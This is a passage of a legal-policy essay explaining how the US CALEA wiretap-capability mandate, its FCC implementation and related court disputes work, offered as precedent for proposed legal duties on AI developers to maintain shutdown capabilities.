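# CALEA and Other Capability Mandates on Communications Carriers as Precedent for AI Shutdown Duties

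## Wiretaps, digital networks and the idea of a capability mandate

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) is a US federal law passed in 1994. It requires telephone companies, and some firms that offer similar services, to build their networks so that police and the FBI can tap a particular customer's calls once they have legal permission. Congress passed it because new equipment had begun to defeat wiretaps that judges had approved.

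CALEA is of interest outside telephone law because it requires companies to have a capability and keep it ready for the government's later use, whereas many government orders only require a company to hand over something it has or do something it can already do. Some lawmakers now want to require developers of artificial intelligence to be able to shut their systems down, and CALEA offers some thirty years of experience with a similar duty.

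CALEA itself gives nobody permission to listen to anything. The permission comes from two older bodies of law.

### Two kinds of surveillance order

Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968 outlawed wiretapping by private persons and allowed police to listen to calls only with a warrant from a judge. In 1928, the Supreme Court had held that tapping a wire was not a search because the agents had neither entered the suspect's house nor taken anything from it (Hurwitz 2017, *EncryptionCongress mod (Apple + CALEA)*). The Court rejected that reasoning in *Katz v. United States* (1967) and extended the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, to conversations that people reasonably expect to be private.

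The U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* sets the conditions for a wiretap warrant. An officer must apply to a judge in writing and under oath. The judge must find probable cause, meaning a reasonable belief based on specific facts, that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit a crime on a statutory list, that the tap will pick up communications about that crime, and that the suspect commonly uses the line or someone is using it for the crime. The judge must also find that normal methods of investigation have failed, or that they look too dangerous or unlikely to succeed. An order lasts at most thirty days before officers must apply again, and they must minimise the interception of unrelated conversations. In an emergency, such as an immediate danger of death, specially designated officers may start without an order if they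 apply for one within forty-eight hours.

Finding out who calls whom is much easier. A pen register records the numbers a telephone dials, and a trap and trace device records the numbers of incoming calls, much as caller ID does. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that the Fourth Amendment does not protect dialled numbers, so Congress was free to choose the legal standard, and in 1986 it chose a low one. Under the U.S. Code's *Pen Registers and Trap and Trace Devices* (2024), a government lawyer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. Once the lawyer does so, the court "shall" issue the order, for up to sixty days. The judge confirms that the lawyer has certified this but does not weigh the evidence.

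The law strongly protects what people say but only weakly protects the numbers they dial. The two were easy to separate when a telephone call produced little more than a voice and a number.

### The duty to help

Title III originally had no provision on whether telephone companies must help with wiretaps. The FBI soon asked a local company for leased lines and connecting bridges to carry out an authorised tap, and the company refused. In 1970 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that judges could not compel the company to help without a statute. Two months later, with little debate, Congress passed one. If the applicant asks, a judge who approves a wiretap must now direct the provider to furnish "all information, facilities, and technical assistance necessary", and the applicant must pay the provider's reasonable expenses.

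That amendment covered wiretaps but not pen registers. The gap led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. New York Telephone Co* (1977). In March 1976 a federal judge authorised the FBI to put pen registers on two telephones at an address on East 14th Street in Manhattan, where agents believed a group was running an illegal gambling business. The judge ordered the telephone company to assist. The company told the agents which wires served the two telephones but refused to lease them spare lines in the same terminal box, which would have let them monitor from a distance. It suggested they string their own cable from the apartment. Agents canvassed the neighbourhood for four days and found nowhere to do this without alerting the gamblers, who were known to watch for surveillance.

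The Supreme Court upheld the order to assist by five votes to four. It relied on the All Writs Act, a statute descended from the first Judiciary Act that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their jurisdiction. That power can reach a third party who has done nothing wrong but could frustrate a court's order. Justice White's majority opinion relied heavily on the facts. The company was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public, and the gamblers were probably using its facilities to commit crimes. The company itself used pen registers to check bills and detect fraud. Complying took minimal effort, the FBI would pay for it, and the surveillance could not have happened without the leased lines.

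The majority added that courts may not impose "unreasonable burdens" on third parties. The appeals court had worried about setting a precedent for forcing unwilling private parties to work for the government. Justice Stevens, dissenting with three colleagues on this point, thought the order exceeded a federal court's limited powers. Congress later included a duty to assist, with compensation, in the 1986 pen register statute.

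All of these rules concern help with an existing network. New York Telephone had spare lines, and the order required it to lease them. The case did not require it to install lines in every terminal box for possible future use by the FBI. The House Judiciary Committee noted in *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), its report on the bill that became CALEA, that no court had ever decided whether companies must design their systems so that they do not impede interception.

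### Why some taps stopped working

For decades, police could tap telephones without a law requiring carriers to build in that capability. In the old network, a pair of copper wires ran from each customer to the local exchange, and an agent who attached equipment anywhere along it could hear every call and capture every digit dialed. If a problem arose, police could settle it with the local telephone monopoly. The break-up of the Bell System, which had run most American telephone service, multiplied the number of companies involved, and new technology moved much of what investigators needed from the customer's wire into the switch, the machine that routes calls.

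Call forwarding is the simplest example of the difficulty. When a customer forwards calls to another number, the switch sends them straight there, so equipment attached to the customer's own wires doesn't pick them up. With speed dialling, the customer presses a key or two and the switch looks up the full number, so a pen register on the line records only the keys pressed. A digital trunk carries many customers' calls as a single stream of data, so somebody has to separate out the call that the warrant covers. A mobile phone has no wires to attach to, so the tap has to happen at the cellular company's switch, and each switch had a limited number of ports for taps.

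The FBI offered Congress a count. At a hearing in March 1994 its director, Louis Freeh, reported that an informal survey of federal, state and local agencies had found 91 incidents. Some people still doubted that there was a problem, so the FBI went back to the agencies and in April presented 183 instances, including the original 91. The House Judiciary Committee published this breakdown:

| Problem | Instances |
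|---|---|
| Too few ports for taps on a cellular system | 54 |
| Dialled digits not available at the same time as the audio | 33 |
| Speed dialling, voice dialling or call waiting | 20 |
| Voice mail | 12 |
| Call forwarding | 10 |
| Long-distance calls to or from a tapped cellular phone | 4 |
| One customer's calls not separable on a shared inward-dialling trunk | 4 |
| One customer's calls not separable on digital Centrex, an office telephone service | 4 |
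| Other | 42 |
| Total | 183 |

The count is decent evidence that agencies were running into trouble, and other evidence supports the same conclusion. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, interviewed telephone companies, switch manufacturers and the FBI in 1992 and found difficulties with call forwarding, fibre-optic lines and ISDN, an early digital telephone service. It also found that the FBI had not adequately defined what it needed. Roy Neel, who spoke for the telephone industry, was asked in August 1994 whether police would soon lose much of their ability to tap. He answered that "in a number of cases with new enhanced services, that is probably true".

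The 183 cases do not show how common the failures were, because the committee's summary does not say how many taps agencies attempted over the same period. The FBI gathered the second half of the cases after sceptics had challenged the first, so it had a strong reason to look hard. The two congressional subcommittees received the details on the understanding that these would not be made public, so outsiders could not check them.

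The largest category, with 54 cases, involved cellular systems that police could tap, but not for enough targets at once. More ports would have solved this without changing how the network handled calls. In March the FBI had attributed only about 11 per cent of its first 91 incidents, or at most ten, to limited cellular capacity, so most of the 54 seem to have come from the second round. In another 33 cases, police had trouble getting the dialled digits together with the sound.

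The D.C. Circuit also later described the 183 instances in stronger terms than the committee had. The committee wrote that agencies "had encountered problems" in them. The court's opinion in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000), which ruled on the scope of CALEA, said that technology had "precluded" agencies from fully carrying out surveillance in all 183. The committee had used "precluded" when describing Freeh's March testimony about the original survey.

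The evidence was probably good enough for the decision Congress faced, since certain features defeated wiretaps and were spreading. The evidence is a much weaker guide to the size of the problem, and therefore to how much money was worth spending on it. Telephone companies and the FBI had already set up a joint committee to work out technical fixes, but companies joined it voluntarily and nobody could enforce its recommendations. The House committee gave these limits as its reason for legislating.

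### Capability and activation

Congress enacted a capability mandate, a law that requires a company to build and keep a technical function whether or not anyone ever uses it. Activation is the separate step in which someone uses the function in a particular case, under a warrant, court order or agency order.

Suppose a city's building code requires every new house to have a gas valve that the gas company can close from the street. The builder pays for the valve, and the owner must keep it working. Most of these valves will never stop a leak. Separate rules decide when the company may close a valve, who must authorise it, and how the family gets its heating back. Someone could reasonably favour requiring the valves but object to letting the company close them without notice, or trust the company entirely but think the valves too expensive or worry that vandals will find them.

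The U.S. *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) separates the capability to intercept communications from the authority to do so. One section requires carriers to ensure that their equipment is "capable of" isolating a customer's communications and delivering them to the government. Another provides that an interception inside the carrier's switching premises "can be activated only" under a court order or other lawful authorisation, and only when an employee of the carrier takes a deliberate step to start it. The standards for obtaining wiretap and pen register orders stayed in the older statutes, and the House committee wrote that the bill would not expand the authority to wiretap.

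A mandate to build a capability and an order to activate it raise different objections. Objections about cost, interference with engineering and the risk that an intruder finds the function apply to the mandate even if no judge ever signs an order, and strict warrant rules do not make the equipment cheaper. Disputes about proof, who decides and how to appeal arise from activation.

Congress is now considering the same kind of duty for AI. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It would pair this mandate with a power to order the capability's use, authorising the Secretary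 of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm.

### Free speech: the basic rules

An AI system produces text, images and sound, so a law about shutting one down may raise a question that the courts never reached under CALEA, which is whether the duty is consistent with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The First Amendment limits the government, not private companies. It applies when a law or an official restricts, punishes or compels expression, which includes publishing a book, marching in a protest and choosing what goes into a newspaper. Most business regulation doesn't raise First Amendment issues. A safety rule for the wiring in a newspaper's pressroom, for example, regulates wiring, even though the presses print speech. Lawyers often spend most of a case arguing about whether a law regulates expression, and for computer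 code and the output of AI systems the answer is still partly open.

How courts treat a law that affects speech depends heavily on whether the law singles out speech by what it is about. A ban on loudspeaker vans after ten at night is content-neutral because it applies whatever the subject or viewpoint, while a ban on loudspeaker vans that discuss the mayor is content-based. Courts distrust content-based laws because such laws let officials pick which ideas people hear.

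That classification usually decides how hard a court looks at the law. There are three levels of scrutiny:

- Rational basis review applies to ordinary regulation that does not restrict protected speech. The law survives if it is a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate aim, and the government nearly always wins.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to most content-neutral laws that restrict speech. The law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must burden no substantially more speech than necessary.
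- Strict scrutiny applies to most content-based laws. The government must show a compelling interest and a law drawn narrowly to serve it, and it usually loses.

Some laws aim at something other than speech but still make speech harder, which lawyers call an incidental burden. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest, because the government had an interest in keeping draft cards intact regardless of what anyone meant by burning them. The Court applied what is now a form of intermediate scrutiny. If a law's link to speech is remote enough, courts may not apply the First Amendment at all. For example, a bookshop that closes because it cannot afford its property tax has no free speech claim against the tax. Judges have no precise measure of how remote the link must be.

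Prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it occurs. The standard example is an injunction that forbids a newspaper to print a story, whereas a libel judgment comes after the story has run. Courts presume such orders unconstitutional and place a heavy burden on the government to defend them, because the public never hears the speech they stop. The doctrine seldom comes up in wiretap law because people on a tapped line can keep talking.

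## What CALEA requires carriers to build and what it forbids the government to dictate

The burden a capability mandate places on a company depends on what the company must build and who chooses the design. CALEA fills about thirteen printed pages, and the duty to build takes up roughly one. Most of the rest limits that duty or covers who writes the technical details and who pays.

The duty falls on telecommunications carriers, mainly firms that transmit or switch communications for the public. It applies only to the parts of their networks that let a customer start, receive or direct a communication. Congress gave carriers four years to prepare, so the duty took effect in October 1998. The U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements* shows no amendment to the list of capabilities since then.

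### Four capabilities

Section 103(a) of the Act first requires a carrier to be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them as they travel, or later if the government accepts a delay. The interception must work "to the exclusion of any other communications", so on a digital trunk the carrier has to separate out the suspect's calls before police receive anything.

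This duty covers only what the carrier carries within its service area. The House Judiciary Committee did not want to guarantee police "one-stop shopping". The suspect's carrier must isolate a forwarded call that passes through its system, but if the network sends the call straight to another company, police have to take an order to that company. Mobile customers can move between networks during a tap, so section 103(d) adds a duty for mobile carriers. When a suspect moves onto another company's network, the original carrier doesn't have to follow the calls, but it must make sure police can find out which company now carries them.

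Carriers must also be able to isolate call-identifying information, meaning dialing or signaling information that shows the origin, direction, destination or termination of a communication. Police must be able to get it before, during or immediately after the call, in a form that lets them match it to that call. The duty is weaker than the one for content because it covers only information "reasonably available to the carrier". The committee explained that a carrier need not modify its system to make other information available. It also explained that call-identifying information includes the digits that route a call to a bank, but not the keys the caller then presses to use the bank's telephone menu.

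When police rely only on pen register authority, which is much easier to get than a wiretap warrant, the call-identifying information they receive under CALEA may not reveal the subscriber's location beyond what the telephone number shows. The committee's draft excluded location from the definition of call-identifying information altogether, but Congress dropped that exclusion from the final text, leaving open whether a full wiretap order would let police get location information.

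The carrier must then be able to deliver what it has isolated in a format that the government can send, over lines or equipment it obtains, to a place away from the carrier's premises. In the New York gambling case, agents spent four days looking for a spot from which to monitor two telephones. Under CALEA, agents can lease a line and listen from their own office. The carrier doesn't have to interpret what it delivers. If the signal is digital at the point of interception, the carrier may pass it on in that form, and police must work out whether it is speech, a fax or data.

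Finally, the carrier must do this unobtrusively and with a minimum of interference with anyone's service. A suspect who hears clicks on the line or loses call waiting may stop talking. The carrier must also protect the communications of everyone the order does not cover, and information about the surveillance, such as whose line police are tapping.

The committee described these requirements as "both a floor and a ceiling". The FBI's director had testified that the bill would neither expand nor reduce police access, and the committee urged industry, police and regulators to interpret it narrowly. The statute does not explicitly set a ceiling, which mattered once industry had written its technical standard, the J-Standard, and the FBI had asked for a "punch list" of further features.

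Section 104 covers how many taps a network can run at once, the largest category in the FBI's 1994 survey. The Attorney General must estimate how many interceptions, pen registers and trap and trace devices agencies will use simultaneously, and publish the figures. Carriers then get at least three years to provide the capacity. But the law treats a carrier as compliant until the Attorney General agrees to reimburse it for the modifications, so an agency that asks for more capacity than it needs has to find the money for it.

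### Who controls the design

Under section 103(b)(1), CALEA does not authorise law enforcement agencies or officers to require a specific design of equipment, services, features or system configurations, or to prohibit a carrier or manufacturer from adopting one.

Section 103(a) of CALEA sets the result a carrier must achieve but lets the carrier decide how to achieve it. A carrier need not make every component of its network tappable, as long as police can intercept each communication at some point that meets the requirements. Early versions of the bill would have barred companies from introducing services that police could not tap, but the version the committee approved lets a company deploy a service that it cannot reasonably bring into compliance.

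The limit applies only to law enforcement agencies and officers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and radio services, can write technical requirements under section 107, and a court can order a carrier to comply under section 108. The committee wrote that courts "may bar the introduction of technology" if police have no other reasonable means of interception and compliance is reasonably achievable. Police also have some influence over design, since the Attorney General consults the industry bodies that write standards and any agency can challenge a standard before the FCC. But the FBI cannot use CALEA to order a telephone company to buy a particular switch.

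Section 103(b)(2) exempts information services, which store, process, retrieve or generate information via telecommunications. The committee's examples included email, online services such as CompuServe, and internet service providers. It read the Act as covering the redirection of a call to voice mail but not the storage of the message. A decade later, a dispute arose over how far the exemption covers telephone calls carried over the internet.

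The same provision exempts private networks and equipment that only connects one carrier to another. The committee had in mind networks for cash machines and bank transfers. Police had little reason to want these opened up because they had not had trouble with them and could already obtain the financial records under banking law. Office switchboards were a harder case because a carrier may have access only to the trunk line into a building and be unable to isolate one employee's calls. The committee still exempted switchboards and urged judges to look very carefully at any request to tap a whole trunk line.

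These exemptions remove only the duty to design a service in advance so that a wiretap will work. Police can still obtain an order to tap an exempt service, and its owner must still give the help the order requires. An exempt company might therefore receive a valid order but be able to do little to carry it out.

### Encryption

Under section 103(b)(3), a carrier must decrypt a communication only if it provided the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt it. If a customer encrypts her calls with her own software, the carrier only has to deliver the encrypted signal. The same is true if the carrier sells her an encrypted service but keeps no key.

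The provision does not require the carrier to keep a key. The committee confirmed that a carrier may deploy encryption it cannot undo, and denied that the bill was a first step towards restricting encryption.

Hurwitz writes that CALEA, as first drafted, would have substantially limited carriers' use of encryption. Congress removed the limits to avoid a fight over the bill, partly because it and the FBI believed that the government's new Escrowed Encryption Standard had dealt with the immediate problem. The standard would have let the government decrypt communications when it needed to, but researchers later found critical flaws in it, and companies turned to stronger encryption.

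Some have since read the provision too broadly. In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple's help to open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple argued that CALEA had settled the matter in its favour. Hurwitz calls that reading "unequivocally wrong", because CALEA concerns the interception of communications at carriers' facilities, whereas the FBI wanted data stored on a device.

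The text gives him good support, because the encryption rule relieves "a telecommunications carrier" of a responsibility, and the FBI was not asking Apple for help as a carrier. Apple's better argument was that Congress had carefully chosen which companies must help with surveillance and how, so courts should not add to the list. The committee's statement that the older duties to assist would continue to apply weakens that argument for wiretaps. But the committee did not mention the All Writs Act, the general statute the Supreme Court had relied on in the New York Telephone case, so its report does less to settle a dispute about a locked phone.

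### The carrier's employee

Section 105 requires both lawful authority and a deliberate step by a carrier employee before a tap can be activated at the carrier's switch. The committee explained that police therefore cannot turn on a tap remotely or, even in an emergency, enter a switching office to set one up without the carrier's knowledge and consent. The rule applies only within the switching premises, so government personnel may still attach a tap themselves to the wire between a customer and the exchange.

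Congress strengthened section 105 before passing the bill. The committee's draft required an employee's intervention for any "court ordered or lawfully authorized" interception. The final text requires both lawful authority and an employee's intervention for any interception on a carrier's premises, so it also covers unauthorized ones. The FCC returned to the section in 2025, when it considered how far carriers must go to keep intruders out.

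Section 105 leaves the procedures to the FCC, which set them out in *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1999). Each carrier must appoint a senior officer or employee whom police can reach at any hour. Before an interception starts, carrier staff need both legal authorisation, such as a judge's order, and authorisation from the carrier. They must check that the order is what it purports to be, that they can carry it out technically, and that it is detailed enough to follow. The rules don't require them to decide whether the judge was right about probable cause.

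A carrier must also keep a signed record of every interception. The FCC's *CALEA System Security and Integrity (SSI) Policies & Procedures Plan* (2024), a checklist for carriers, gives the contents:

- the telephone number or circuit
- the date and time the interception began
- the officer who presented the authorisation
- the person who signed it
- the type of interception
- the employee responsible for overseeing it

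The record would help an investigator trace an improper tap if the tap went through the carrier's staff, but it would be much less useful against someone who had broken into the switch. Carriers must also report unauthorised surveillance and breaches of their procedures to the affected police agencies within a reasonable time.

Some companies told the FCC that it should write no new rules. The FCC replied that the Communications Act required it to, but it reduced the paperwork it had first proposed. It set no deadline for responding to a wiretap order, declined to "micro-manage" carriers' internal policies, and required carriers to keep the records for a reasonable period instead of ten years. Carriers of every size still had to file their procedures with the FCC.

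### Manufacturers and standards

Most carriers buy their switches, so a duty on carriers alone would have been hard to meet. Section 106 requires carriers to consult their suppliers and requires the suppliers to provide the necessary features or modifications on a reasonably timely basis and at a reasonable charge. The committee expected carriers to get compliant equipment mainly through ordinary contracts, by specifying it and paying for it. It saw fines on manufacturers as a fallback for when the market failed.

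Section 103(a) describes capabilities but gives no message formats, connection types or time limits, so an engineer could not build a switch from it. Section 107 lets industry fill in the detail. The Attorney General must consult industry associations and standard-setting organisations, representatives of users, and state utility commissions. If a carrier meets a publicly available standard that an industry association or standard-setting organisation has adopted to implement section 103, the law treats the carrier as compliant. This safe harbor also covers manufacturers.

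A carrier may meet the requirements without using the standard, but it then loses the certainty of the safe harbor. If no standard exists, a carrier may still introduce a new service, but it must meet section 103. The committee anticipated the complaint that Congress was handing lawmaking to private companies. Among other precedents, it cited a 1908 Supreme Court decision that allowed the American Railway Association to set the standard height of draw bars, which couple freight cars.

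Anyone who thinks a standard deficient can petition the FCC to replace it with a rule. That includes the FBI, a carrier and a privacy group. Any rule the FCC writes must:

1. meet the capability requirements by cost-effective methods
2. protect the privacy and security of communications that police have no authority to intercept
3. minimise the cost to residential telephone customers
4. serve the national policy of encouraging new technologies and services
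5. give carriers reasonable time and conditions for the transition

The committee's draft required the FCC to protect privacy and encourage innovation, and Congress added cost-effectiveness and residential bills to the criteria. The statute does not rank these criteria, though they can conflict, since the cheapest way to give police a feature may also give them more than the order allows.

Section 107(c) also allowed a carrier to ask the FCC for extensions of up to two years each for equipment it had installed before the duty took effect. The FCC could grant one only if the carrier could not reasonably comply using technology available before the deadline.

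### What a court must find

Congress put CALEA's enforcement powers in the U.S. Code's title on crimes and criminal procedure, next to the wiretap rules. If a judge has authorised a wiretap or pen register and finds that the carrier has failed to comply with CALEA, the judge may order the carrier to comply at once and may order the manufacturer to supply what the carrier needs. The Attorney General can also sue a carrier, a manufacturer or a support company when no particular wiretap is at issue.

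Under section 108, the court must make two findings before it issues either kind of order. It must find that police have no reasonably available alternative, either through other technology or through another carrier. It must also find that compliance is reasonably achievable with available technology, or would have been "if timely action had been taken", so a carrier can't benefit from its own delay. The first requirement can excuse a carrier that has plainly fallen short, if police can get the same calls elsewhere. The committee wanted police to intercept at the most reasonable place.

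A court that orders a carrier to comply may also impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each day of violation. The penalty runs from the date of the order, or a later date the court sets, so a carrier could neglect CALEA for years and owe nothing under this provision until a judge ordered it to comply. A year of violations after that could cost up to $3.65 million, apart from any punishment for contempt of court. That might ruin a small rural company but would have little effect on a national one. The judge must consider factors including the company's ability to pay, its good faith and the length of its delay. The FCC has separate powers under the Communications Act to penalise carriers that break its rules on employees and records.

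### When compliance costs too much

Section 109 divides equipment by installation date. For equipment in place on or before 1 January 1995, the Attorney General may agree to pay the reasonable cost of modification, and Congress authorised $500 million over four years for the Act as a whole. The committee described payment as mandatory, but the enacted text uses "may" and makes payment subject to appropriations. If a carrier asked for payment and the government refused, the law treated the old equipment as compliant until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it.

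Carriers normally pay for anything newer. A carrier or any other interested person can ask the FCC to decide that compliance is not reasonably achievable for a particular piece of equipment or service, and the FCC must answer within a year. It considers whether compliance would impose "significant difficulty or expense" on the carrier or its users. It also has to weigh ten listed factors:

- public safety and national security
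- basic residential telephone rates
- the privacy and security of communications outside the order
- the need for cost-effective methods
- the nature and cost of the equipment or service
- how the equipment or service operates
- the policy of encouraging new technology
- the carrier's financial resources
- competition
- how far design work had begun before 1995

An eleventh factor lets the FCC consider anything else it thinks appropriate. With so many factors and no weights, a carrier would struggle to predict the FCC's decision.

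Suppose a rural company with 2,000 customers would have to spend $400,000, or $200 a customer, to make a new switch tappable. If the FCC finds that this is not reasonably achievable, the Attorney General may pay the additional reasonable cost of making it so. If the Attorney General declines, the law treats the company as compliant, and police do not get the wiretap capability on that switch.

| Situation | Who pays | If the government does not pay |
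|---|---|---|
| Equipment installed by 1 January 1995 | The Attorney General may agree to pay | The equipment counts as compliant until the carrier replaces or significantly upgrades it |
| Newer equipment, compliance reasonably achievable | The carrier | The carrier must still comply |
| Newer equipment, FCC finds compliance not reasonably achievable | The Attorney General may pay the additional cost | The carrier counts as compliant |
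| Extra capacity for simultaneous taps | The Attorney General may agree to reimburse | The carrier counts as compliant with the capacity notice |

The government therefore has to pay for a capability or do without it, unless the equipment is newer and the carrier can reasonably afford to make it comply. That gives an agency some reason to ask whether a capability is worth its price. The incentive is much weaker in the ordinary case, where the carrier pays and can pass the cost on to its customers.

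### One wiretap from order to delivery

When federal agents investigating a drug ring want to listen to calls on a suspect's mobile phone, they depend on work that began well before the investigation.

1. The manufacturer sells the carrier a switch that can isolate a subscriber's calls. Section 106 requires it to make that feature available at a reasonable charge. If the switch meets the published industry standard, section 107 gives the carrier its safe harbor.
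2. An agent applies to a judge, who finds probable cause and signs an order for up to thirty days. At the agent's request the order directs the carrier to help. Title III governs this step, and CALEA plays no part in it.
3. The agent takes the order to the person the carrier has named as its contact for police. The FCC's rules under section 105 require the carrier to have someone available day and night.
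4. An employee checks the order and gets the carrier's own authorisation to proceed, under the same rules.
5. The employee turns on the interception at the switch. Section 105 prevents the agent from doing this herself.
6. The carrier's switch separates the suspect's calls from everybody else's, as section 103(a)(1) requires, and picks out the numbers and signals that identify each call, as section 103(a)(2) requires.
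7. The carrier delivers both in a format that can travel over a line the agents have leased to their own office, under section 103(a)(3). The agents pay the carrier's reasonable expenses under Title III.
8. Throughout, the carrier keeps the tap unnoticeable and protects other customers' calls, under section 103(a)(4).
9. Within a reasonable time after the tap starts, the responsible employee signs a record of it, under the FCC's rules.

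If the suspect drives into an area that another company serves, section 103(d) requires the first carrier to make sure the agents can learn which company has taken over. If she uses her own encryption software, section 103(b)(3) doesn't require the carrier to help the agents read her communications. In an emergency, section 103(c) lets the carrier meet its delivery duty by allowing agents to monitor on its premises, but only if there is no other way and the carrier agrees.

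The switch may also be unable to isolate her calls. The agents can then return to the judge, who can order the carrier to comply under section 108 only after finding that the agents have no reasonable alternative and that the carrier can reasonably comply, or could have if it had acted in time. The order sets a reasonable deadline and may impose the daily fine. But if the FCC has decided under section 109 that compliance is not reasonably achievable for that switch, the judge cannot order the carrier to provide the capability unless the Attorney General has agreed to pay the additional cost.

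## Court challenges over which capabilities the statute covers, 1998 to 2002

CALEA defines call-identifying information as information that shows the origin, direction, destination or termination of a communication. The Act doesn't mention busy tones, hold buttons or the digits a caller presses after someone answers. Carriers, the FBI, privacy groups and the FCC argued until 2002 over whether the definition covered them. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled on the question in August 2000. In January 2002 it decided a separate dispute over how many taps a carrier must be able to run at once.

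### The J-Standard

A subcommittee of the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), a standards body, set out to write the industry standard that would give carriers their safe harbor. Police agencies, carriers and manufacturers all had votes on the subcommittee, according to an FCC press release (1999). After two years of proceedings and long negotiations with the FBI, TIA published an interim standard, J-STD-025 (the J-Standard).

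The J-Standard defined the four statutory words as telephone numbers. The origin was the caller's number, and the destination was the number she called. The direction was a number the network redirected the call to or from, and the termination was the number of the person who finally received it. The standard also limited what a carrier had to collect by treating information as "reasonably available" only if it was present at the interception point because the network needed it to process the call.

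The standard went beyond telephone numbers in two places. Carriers had to report which antenna tower a suspect's mobile phone connected to at the beginning and end of each call. The standard also covered packet-mode communications, which a network splits into small packets, each with a header that contains the address and a payload that contains part of the message. Carriers had to deliver both the header and the payload, even if police had only a pen register order, which does not entitle them to the message.

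The Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy group, asked the FCC to remove both features. It argued that tower locations would turn mobile phones into tracking devices and that packet data would give police the content of messages without a warrant. The Justice Department and the FBI thought the standard was too narrow and asked the FCC to add nine features, known as the "punch list".

### What the FCC added and refused

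The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (1999) dealt only with these eleven disputed features. Three other civil liberties groups objected that this shielded the rest of the industry standard from public scrutiny, but the FCC replied that nobody had petitioned against the rest. The FCC kept tower locations and packet data in the standard and divided the nine punch list requests as follows. The cost figures are the revenue five manufacturers expected from selling each feature to carriers.

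| Feature | What police would receive | Manufacturers' estimate | Decision in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialed digit extraction | Digits the suspect presses after a call connects | $121 million | Added |
| Party hold, join and drop | Notice of who is on a conference call at each moment | $64 million | Added |
| Subject-initiated dialing and signaling | Notice that the suspect has used a feature such as call forwarding | $35 million | Added |
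| In-band and out-of-band signaling | Notice of signals sent to the suspect, such as a busy tone | $57 million | Added |
| Conference call content | The conversation on calls the suspect sets up | $37 million | Added in part |
| Timing information | Call data within a fixed time, with a time stamp | $20 million | Added in part |
| Surveillance status | Confirmation that the tap is working | $37 million | Refused |
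| Continuity check tone | A tone showing that the line to the police is working | $3 million | Refused |
| Feature status | Notice that the suspect has added or dropped a service | $40 million | Refused |

The FCC required carriers to let police listen to a suspect's conference call while the suspect was taking part or had it on hold. Carriers did not have to provide the rest of the call after the suspect hung up, because the others were no longer talking through the suspect's service. The FBI had asked for call data within three seconds 99 per cent of the time, but the FCC required it within eight seconds 95 per cent of the time.

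The FCC based the three refusals on its reading that the Act requires equipment to be "capable of" interception but does not require carriers to verify that capability continually. The Justice Department had argued that carriers must check each tap because the Act requires them to "ensure" that their equipment can carry out interceptions. Carriers could still offer the checks voluntarily or for payment.

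The FCC analyzed cost only superficially. The cellular industry's association put the cost of the J-Standard alone at over $4 billion. The FCC relied instead on the manufacturers' estimates of $916 million for the J-Standard and $414 million for the whole punch list, though it conceded that these left out some of the carriers' costs. Using the J-Standard as a comparison, it found each feature's cost "not so exorbitant as to require automatic exclusion". Carriers had until 30 September 2001 to provide the six features.

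### The bank account number

Dialed digit extraction was the most expensive item and raised the hardest privacy problem. Suppose police have a pen register order, but no wiretap warrant, for a woman's home telephone. She dials a toll-free number to reach a long-distance company and then keys in her brother's number. Later she calls her bank and keys her account number into its automated system.

Suppose a woman calls a toll-free number and keys in her brother's number to reach him, then calls her bank and keys in her account number. Her local telephone company uses the toll-free number and the bank's number to route the two calls. It doesn't need the digits she keys in afterwards, which travel as tones on the same channel as her voice. Her brother's number is call-identifying information because it shows where the first call is going. The account number is part of what she tells the bank,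 and police normally need a wiretap warrant for that. Both are strings of tones, and no technology at the time could separate them.

The J-Standard did not require the local company to pick out the account number or the destination number that a caller dialed after reaching a long-distance service. The FCC's 1999 ruling required the company to run equipment that detected the tones and to send the police all the digits, including the account number.

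Industry proposed three other ways for police to get the brother's number, and the FCC rejected all of them. Police could obtain a wiretap warrant, but that would raise the standard of proof for information that a pen register order should cover. They could take a pen register order to the long-distance company, but that could take too long, especially if the caller used several such companies. They could also have the local company send them the whole audio channel under a pen register order and extract the digits with their own equipment, but that would let them hear the conversation. The last two methods would also move costs from carriers to police.

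The FCC had a Justice Department estimate that police would spend as much as $20 million a year to extract the digits on their own. At that rate, police would take about six years to spend the $121 million that manufacturers expected to earn from putting the feature in carriers' switches. The FCC did not make this comparison. It required the feature even though it wrote that it was concerned about access to bank account numbers and that it was unclear whether the alternatives would be much cheaper.

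### United States Telecom Association v. FCC

Telephone companies and privacy groups challenged the ruling in the D.C. Circuit, which decided the case in August 2000. They contested the four punch-list items the FCC had added in full and the tower-location and packet-data features, but not the other five punch-list decisions.

Courts at that time reviewed an agency's reading of a statute under a rule that the Supreme Court set in *Chevron* in 1984 and abandoned in 2024. A judge first asked whether Congress had directly answered the question in dispute. If it had, the judge applied that answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge accepted the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable.

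The petitioners tried to win at the first step by arguing that "call-identifying information" clearly means only telephone numbers. That reading would have defeated the requirements covering tower locations and all four punch-list items.

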